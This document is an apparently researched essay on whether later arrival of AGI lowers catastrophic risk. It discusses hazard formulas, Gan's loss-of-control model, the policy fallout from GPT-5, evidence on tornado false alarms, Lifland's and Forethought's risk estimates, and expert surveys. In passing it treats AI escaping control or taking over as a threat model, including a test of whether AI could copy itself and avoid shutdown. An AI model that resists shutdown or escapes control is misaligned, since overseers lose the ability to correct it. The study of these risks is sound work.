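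A late superintelligence means more exposure to these systems only if the systems themselves are delayed less. Suppose AI that can help terrorists make a pathogen adds a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. People expect it in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030. If both arrive ten years late, exposure still lasts three years and the added risk totals about 3%. If only superintelligence is late, exposure lasts 13 years and the added risk totals about 12%. A general slowdown in AI is therefore much safer than one that delays only superintelligence, unless people use the extra years to build defences against the weaker systems. Some weaker AI could help, for example by speeding up vaccine design.

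Gan considers a different danger, that AI systems escape human control while companies are still improving them. Operating a dangerous model adds risk every month, and each step to a stronger model adds a separate training risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the total operating risk but leaves the total training risk unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime. A pause stops the training risk while it lasts, but the operating risk continues.

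In Gan's scenario, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the chance of permanently losing control is 75% if a company develops AI at full speed for 18 months. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path about a year late. Because its stock of chips keeps growing, the delayed path would use a smaller share of them and leave more for safety research. The chance of losing control would fall to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay.

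A later pause may allow more useful research, but people are less protected in the months before it. The 8% depends on early research still working on later models, and Gan finds that the plan requires more productive research if that knowledge loses its value.

### When safe AI leaves dangers behind

The survival formula assumed that a successful superintelligence would end every other risk. But a superintelligence might design defences against any virus and still be unable to stop two governments from going to war, or its owners might use it to make new weapons.

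Suppose success lowers the background hazard from $h$ to $h'$ and not to zero. The chance of surviving to some distant year $H$ is then

$$e^{-hT}\,(1-r)\,e^{-h'(H-T)} = e^{-h'H}\,e^{-(h-h')T}\,(1-r).$$

The factor $e^{-h'H}$ is the same whenever the launch happens, so only the difference $h-h'$ affects the best time. If the hazard is 1% a year and safe AI would halve it, the best wait rises from about 12 years to 24. If safe AI would leave the other dangers unchanged, they are no reason to hurry. Doubts about how much superintelligence could protect humanity therefore strengthen the case for a longer wait.

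The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity can bring existential risk down to a very low level and keep it there, as Harris (2023) reports in *Summary*. Thorstad also doubts that growing wealth will achieve this, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids his criticism. An AI that appeared safe at launch could also turn out to be dangerous later. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider that extinction risk might persist because the AI's values become fixed before anyone notices the problem. If that made the world more dangerous than it was before launch, $h-h'$ would be negative, and even a high risk of war or pandemics would be no reason to launch sooner.

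## How missed forecasts affect readiness

If experts warn that AGI will arrive by 2027 and it does not, people may take the danger less seriously and governments may stop preparing. The world could then be less ready for AGI in 2035 than it was in 2027.

A missed forecast reduces readiness only if the warning had a date, the date passes or seems to pass, and people then lose trust in the warning and prepare less. The harm depends on what they give up. Suppose a government expects AGI in 2030 and has 100 people testing AI models for dangerous abilities that year, but AGI comes in 2035. If the team makes no progress in those five years, the government has wasted the time and the risk is only postponed. If ministers cut the team to 40 because the forecast was wrong, the government is worse prepared than if AGI had arrived in 2030, and the conditional risk rises.

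### The reaction to GPT-5

In the first half of 2025, forecasts of AGI within a few years were common in Silicon Valley. Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025) recalls that Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In April Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said AGI was three to five years away. Politicians were beginning to take notice. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI "until we know it's safe".

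OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in early August went badly. The system that chose which model answered each question malfunctioned, and customers disliked the usage limits and the new personality. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that the larger problem was the name. OpenAI had led people to expect that a new number meant a much bigger model trained with far more computing power, but GPT-5 was a refinement. Its score on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete was still in line with the earlier rapid trend.

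Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks called AGI overhyped. Altman was now calling AGI "not a super-useful term", and Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), hardly any forecast of AGI had missed its date, and even Altman's suggestion that it might come in 2025 had four months left. Mowshowitz compares Krishnan's claim to dismissing a 1906 warning of a great-power war because none had broken out by 1911. He accepts that GPT-5 was reasonable evidence against AGI within six months or perhaps a year, but not against AGI within the several years that matter for policy.

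Mowshowitz also acknowledges that Amodei missed when he predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. One commenter objected that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or in the whole economy.

These reactions are evidence that some influential people lost confidence in short timelines, but they do not measure public trust. Some of the people playing AGI down also had an interest in doing so. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman's change of vocabulary was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. Most of the people who had been giving warnings continued to do so. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces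 interviews in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others explained why they were still worried.

### What happened to policy

In 2023, Altman told Congress that releasing AI gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. Within about a week of GPT-5's launch, Transformer suggested that the model might have undone much of that benefit, because preparing for transformative AI would now seem less urgent. There is little sign that this prediction came true.

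The launch of GPT-5 cannot have caused the federal government's turn against AI safety rules. That turn came months earlier, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked a Biden order that required AI companies to safety-test their models and share the results with the government. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the White House's AI Action Plan to 23 July, about two weeks before GPT-5.

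In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to stop states from regulating AI. The order came after GPT-5's release, but the effort to block state regulation began before it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account of his policy, notes that Congress had already declined to pass such a ban. California, by contrast, had added regulation in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. An industry group was urging him to oppose the bill in the week after GPT-5's launch.

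The launch of GPT-5 gave opponents of regulation a talking point, but they were already opposed. It may still have discouraged officials from starting new work, which would be hard to detect because there would be no record of plans they never made.

### Concern returned in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the White House was discussing an executive order to set up a working group on AI oversight. One option was a formal government review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the administration's change of position to Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws that the government saw it as a national security threat and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access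 from about 50 companies to 120.

By then, Sacks had left his post as the president's special adviser on AI. Public anger about data centres was also setting the administration against its supporters. By September, Sacks was complaining that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", which is evidence against the idea that GPT-5 had permanently discredited the warnings.

Although the warnings may have lost some trust in August 2025, within a year the government was taking AI risk more seriously than it had before GPT-5. This is good evidence against lasting damage, at least when AI keeps improving quickly. It is weaker evidence about a delay of ten or twenty years, because officials changed their minds after seeing what a new model could do, and a long delay might not produce such a model. They were also mainly concerned about cyberattacks rather than AI escaping human control.

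*The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that policy can't be sustained by concern that rises and falls with each new model. There will be more disappointing releases, and each will matter more as AI becomes more capable. A government that needs three years to build its defences has to start before a new model causes alarm.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

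Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding. Nautilus reports that the evacuation siren in the town of Carnation, Washington, went off by mistake several times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site, waited, and found that "nobody's coming up". But one town's experience isn't enough to tell how common this is.

Researchers have studied the question most closely for tornadoes, since about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for other influences on casualties, they found that a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They could not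 observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied behaviour directly by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, people's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. The county's actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and how common they thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. It is therefore unclear how false alarms could have changed their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

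A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought about 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual figure averaged about 87%. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, and 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. However, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with very high false alarm rates. The study therefore had little chance of showing how people behave when false alarms are rare.

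Other research supports the claim that forecast errors reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a regional survey and found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

Experiments can test cause and effect more directly because researchers control how many false alarms each person sees. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that false alarms had a significant but moderate effect on the 354 participants. But according to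 Lim and colleagues, reducing the false-alarm ratio in that experiment did not significantly improve compliance.

Together, these studies suggest that false alarms probably make people respond less, but that the effect is modest and does not always appear.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The counties in the 2019 study had each received about a dozen tornado warnings in five years. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for it, and a single famous missed forecast could matter far more than one false tornado warning. Preparing for AGI also takes years of money and political effort, whereas a family can shelter from a tornado in minutes with little effort. The few officials who decide whether to prepare for AGI have many other reasons to act or not.

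The most important difference between tornado warnings and AGI forecasts is that people can safely leave the shelter when a tornado warning expires, but the danger from AGI may still be coming after the forecast date passes. People who conclude from the delay that the danger was never real will relax too soon.

A false alarm can also follow from a perfectly good warning. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, had 489 students play a game in which sheltering at the first forecast cost 303 points, and being caught outside a shelter by a tornado cost 1,500. Sheltering at that price is worthwhile if the chance of a tornado is above

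$$\frac{303}{1500} \approx 20\%.$$

A student who always sheltered at a 25% chance would be playing well, even though three out of four of those alarms would be false. Similarly, if precautions against an AI disaster cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, they are worth buying whenever the chance of the disaster is above 5%. A government that follows this rule should expect most of its precautions to look unnecessary afterwards.

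The game also tested how to word a warning, and students who saw a percentage chance understood the forecasts best, made the best decisions and had the most trust in the forecasts. Gulacsik and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stating the probability preserves trust better than reducing false alarms does. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) similarly advises warning agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism.

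### The dispute over dated scenarios

A scenario with a date attracts much more attention than a warning that AGI will arrive eventually, and is much easier to test. *AI 2027* went viral, and its creators could later grade its predictions for 2025 against what happened.

People may remember a forecast's date and forget its uncertainty. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also blames talk of imminent AGI for making governments want the technology and use unreliable AI in war. If he is right, a missed forecast could slow the race to build AGI as well as weaken preparations for it, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

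*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes that people pause and seriously rethink their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. The author compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The author's parents greeted each new alarm with "Yep. This again", having lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation.

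One post accepts that AI poses a real problem but suggests that some of the dread may come from personal trauma. Its better argument is that fear helps in a short emergency, such as a house fire, but exhausts people without saving them when the danger unfolds over decades, like a house sinking into quicksand. A long delay could therefore weaken preparations that depend on fear, even if nobody stops believing the warning.

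The main objection in the comments was that 2028 is the wrong year. One commenter thought most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so the proposed test would make no sense for about 80% of registered predictions. As a compromise, another participant argued that since social media spreads the most surprising forecasts, people who became worried through viral scenarios should re-evaluate if 2028 is uneventful.

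Someone also asked whether the date in *AI 2027* was sincere or chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he "honestly thought the timeline was that short". He also pointed out that a footnote on the scenario's front page gave later median dates than 2027, and that he had mentioned his own later date in interviews. This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but many more people will see the title than the footnote, and if 2027 ends without AGI, many of them will think the forecast failed.

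Another participant doubted that publishing probabilities would help, because most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain. The tornado game suggests that people can do better. But its players saw 40 storms and lost points for mistakes, while most people who hear about AGI forecasts get no such practice.

Forecasters could at least display the probability prominently and state in advance what would count against their forecasts, because, as the post points out, supporters of a failed scenario could always claim that the warning had prevented it. Forecasters could also say which changes in a forecast should affect policy. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that moving the median arrival date from six years away to 15 should make little difference to what people do, but that a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance of fully automated AI research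 within three years should matter much more.

Governments can also tie precautions to what AI can do. If a law requires outside inspections once a model can automate AI research, the requirement still applies even if that model arrives ten years late.

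## Estimates of AI risk for different arrival dates

Many people have published a date for AGI and a probability of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has given a separate probability for each possible date. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) noted this gap, asked others for such estimates and gave his own. Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%.

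| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The risk of catastrophe falls slowly with later AI arrival, by about a third of a percentage point for each year of delay between the mid-2030s and 2050. That is less than the one point a year McAleese assumed and more than the tenth of a point in the simulation based on Carlsmith's argument.

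By these estimates, a forecast date passing without AGI lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only slightly. Lifland's estimate falls from 50% to 49% if 2030 passes without AGI, and to 47% if 2040 does too. The risk of catastrophe by a fixed date would fall much more. Assuming that catastrophe follows soon after AGI arrives, the risk by 2060 would start at 33% and fall to 20% once 2040 had passed without AGI, mostly because catastrophe would be delayed past 2060 rather than avoided.

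Lifland's reasons explain why his estimates change little with the arrival date. He divided his 50% chance of success into three parts. Ten percentage points came from scenarios where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so the date hardly matters. Another 20 came from scenarios where researchers solve a hard problem without much help from governments. He thought extra years would help most in these scenarios, by giving the field time to grow, but a later date might also mean less time to study powerful systems. The last 20 depended on governments and companies slowing down at the right moment. He was unsure whether a later date would help at all with this, because it would probably bring more early accidents that served as warnings, but the leading developers might by then be people who cared less about alignment.

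Eli Lifland's later work pays more attention to the time available during takeoff. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he discusses the scenario's happier ending, in which the leading company slows down for a few months and gets alignment right. The team had tried to write a good ending for a world where alignment needed much longer, but could not find a realistic political route to it. Lifland says that even in the published ending, the company could not be very confident that its AI was safe.

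### Why a forecast can fall faster than the danger

In October 2022 Daniel Kokotajlo noted that Lifland's question was now on Metaculus, a forecasting website. By November 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022) showed a risk of 28% for arrival in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. It showed 50% for both periods before 2030, but that may only be the form's default value. The column was labelled as the user's own prediction, so these figures may not be the crowd's.

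If they are, the slope is much steeper than Lifland's between the 2030s and the following two decades, and then almost flat. But even a reliable slope would not measure how much a delay would reduce risk, because the arrival date is also evidence about what sort of technology AI is.

Suppose there are two theories. On the first, AGI is powerful and hard to control, carries a 30% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and has a 10% chance of arriving after 2040. On the second, AGI is an ordinary tool with a 2% risk whenever it arrives and a 70% chance of arriving after 2040. A forecaster who finds the theories equally likely puts the overall risk at 16%. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, the second theory becomes seven times as likely as the first, and the forecaster's estimate falls to 5.5%. The forecaster has good reason to worry less, even though waiting does not make AGI safer under either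 theory. But a government that delayed AGI by law until after 2040 would not lower the risk, because a delay caused by law would not show which theory was right.

### Late by accident and late on purpose

A risk estimate for "AGI in the 2040s" averages over all the ways AGI could take that long. Progress might be slow, or governments might delay AGI until they trust the safety work. Suppose slow progress accounts for 80% of the cases and carries a 50% risk, while deliberate delay accounts for the other 20% and carries a 20% risk. The average is 44%, which doesn't match the risk in either case.

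Estimates of how much deliberate delay could reduce risk are often much more optimistic than Lifland's table. In one online debate, a participant thought a well-timed, safety-motivated pause of about five years could halve existential risk. An opponent doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

The first participant also said they would accept a year's delay if it cut existential risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold allowed for roughly a 1% chance each year of a shock, such as a war, that could leave worse actors in control of AI. If the risk were 20%, halving it over five years would reduce it by an average of two percentage points a year, 20 times the threshold. A reduction of a third of a point a year, as in the middle of Lifland's table, would still be about three times the threshold.

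Governments able to agree on a five-year pause would probably also be more careful with AI in other ways, such as inspecting companies or refusing to release a suspicious model. The low risk that people expect after a pause is therefore partly due to such governments, which a decade of slow research would not produce.

The same difference helps explain why the AI Futures Project wants a deliberate ten-year delay, even though arrival a decade later lowers the risk by only about five points in Lifland's 2022 table. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path will not allow that time.

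### Whether people who expect AI later worry less

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' forecasts of AI's arrival moved 13 years earlier, which allows a rough test of whether they considered earlier arrival more dangerous. If they did, their estimates of harm should have risen. Instead, Grace and colleagues found that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

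The stable median is weak evidence that researchers see no link between arrival date and risk, because much else changed between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI safety became front-page news, and the second survey included four more publication venues. Still, the stability is striking given how far forecasts of arrival have moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts of AGI's arrival shifted from mid-century towards the near term over about five years.

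Grace and colleagues also asked respondents more directly what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 39% faster and 27% the current speed. The answers cover benefits as well as dangers, so someone who chose "faster" might still think that slower was safer. Even so, AI researchers in 2023 did not generally regard delay as good.

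*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, in which 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If nearly everyone rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. Perhaps they had in mind catastrophes that do not require AGI, or thought researchers should worry about things that other people can ignore.

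Comparing professions shows no simple pattern. Safety researchers disagreed most strongly both that AGI was too far away and that people overstate the risks. But industry engineers were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too distant, and slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. The sample included only 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship, so these differences could easily change in another sample. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

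Survey respondents said when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it. The main finding was that certain opinions tended to occur together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner, to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and to know less about safety research. The reverse tended to be true of those who saw it as an agent with its own drives.

People's forecasts of when AI will arrive and how much harm it will do could be correlated even if nobody thought that delay had any effect, because both may reflect a general view of AI. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary software tool will probably expect it to take a long time to match people and to do little damage when it does. In a survey of attendees at an AI safety summit, respondents leaned slightly towards spending fewer resources on AI takeover, almost entirely because of those with longer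 timelines. Those respondents may have thought that the extra years would make takeover less likely, or they may never have found takeover very plausible. To distinguish these explanations, a survey would have to ask each person to estimate the risk for several arrival dates, as Lifland did.

The best evidence on the causes of these disagreements comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exchange between sceptics and worried experts, described earlier. The institute found that the two groups disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would push them towards predicting both a later arrival and a lower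 risk.

The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. Questions about progress on many ordinary AI capabilities were not good for this, so news that such capabilities were late would have settled little. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. If no such ability appeared, the worried experts would relax somewhat, because AI would have advanced for years without becoming dangerous in that way.

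The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their reason is almost the reverse of the argument that later arrival lowers risk, since they were reassured by how people responded to fast progress.

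### Forethought's case against focusing on short timelines

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) questions whether people who want to reduce AI risk can do the most good by preparing for early arrival, even if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" here means the good that a person's work would do if AI arrived at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is.

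Forethought thinks that AI takeover is probably less likely on the later dates, because society would have put more resources into preventing it and would know more. Takeoff would probably also be slower, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI arrives later and then also advances more slowly. Second, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest route and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. The worry about unused chips is a reason to expect the opposite.

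Earlier arrival might be safer, mainly because early superintelligence would be more likely to come from today's methods, which may be unusually safe. Current models learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of human values. A later system might instead learn mostly by winning games or completing tasks, which could make human goals harder to instil.

Avoiding takeover is only part of a good outcome, however. A tiny group might seize power, or a war or pandemic might do lasting damage. Forethought expects early arrival to raise the danger of a coup, because takeoff would be fast and institutions unprepared. It expects late arrival to give China more influence and to add years in which AI-assisted pandemics or a great-power war could strike. Two of its researchers each estimated the chance of a near-best future, assuming no takeover:

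| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

Preventing a takeover is worth about 30% more in 2035 than in 2027 by the first researcher's estimates, and about 50% more by the second's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger cut. Donors probably cannot, because new organisations take years to absorb large sums, so they should concentrate on dates closer to 2035. People working on other problems, such as preventing coups, may do the most good if AI comes later still, because their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover.

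A crude calculation shows how this complicates the question of whether later is safer. Combining the first researcher's figures with Lifland's risks of 60%, 55% and 50% gives chances of a near-best future of about 8%, 12% and 7%, so the latest date comes out worst even though takeover is least likely then. With the second researcher's figures, 2027 is worst. (Lifland's numbers concern AGI, not automated research, and his idea of catastrophe may overlap with some of Forethought's other dangers.)

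The two researchers had expected the longest timelines to look best, but changed their minds largely because of China. They say their ranking could have been reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day. The estimates also depend on contestable judgments about which governments would use AI well. The note's reasoning about leverage is more durable than its estimates, and shows that the most dangerous arrival date is not necessarily the one most worth preparing for.

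### How much weight these numbers can bear

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and nobody can build one in the usual way. Metaculus plans to settle its question in January 2125, but if humanity went extinct, no forecaster would be alive to receive credit for predicting it. Most questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's project will have answers in 2030. These will show who was better at predicting the near future, but the institute leaves open how much that should count in judging forecasts for 2100.

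Debate has not produced agreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

The wording of a question can change forecasts substantially. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and asked others for the year by which that chance would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. If wording can double the expected wait, a five-point difference between one period and the next in Lifland's table is too small to be meaningful.

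Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability may be the wrong tool, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a decision-maker may need to know both figures. An honest estimate of how much a ten-year delay would reduce the risk might likewise range from not at all to more than half.

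*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, even though nobody can find an objective probability. That seems right when the decision would be the same across the whole range of estimates. A government can fund alignment research without knowing whether the risk in 2040 is 50% or 15%. But if it planned to cut that research because AGI was ten years late, it would be relying on estimates of how much the delay lowers the risk, and the published numbers are too uncertain for that.
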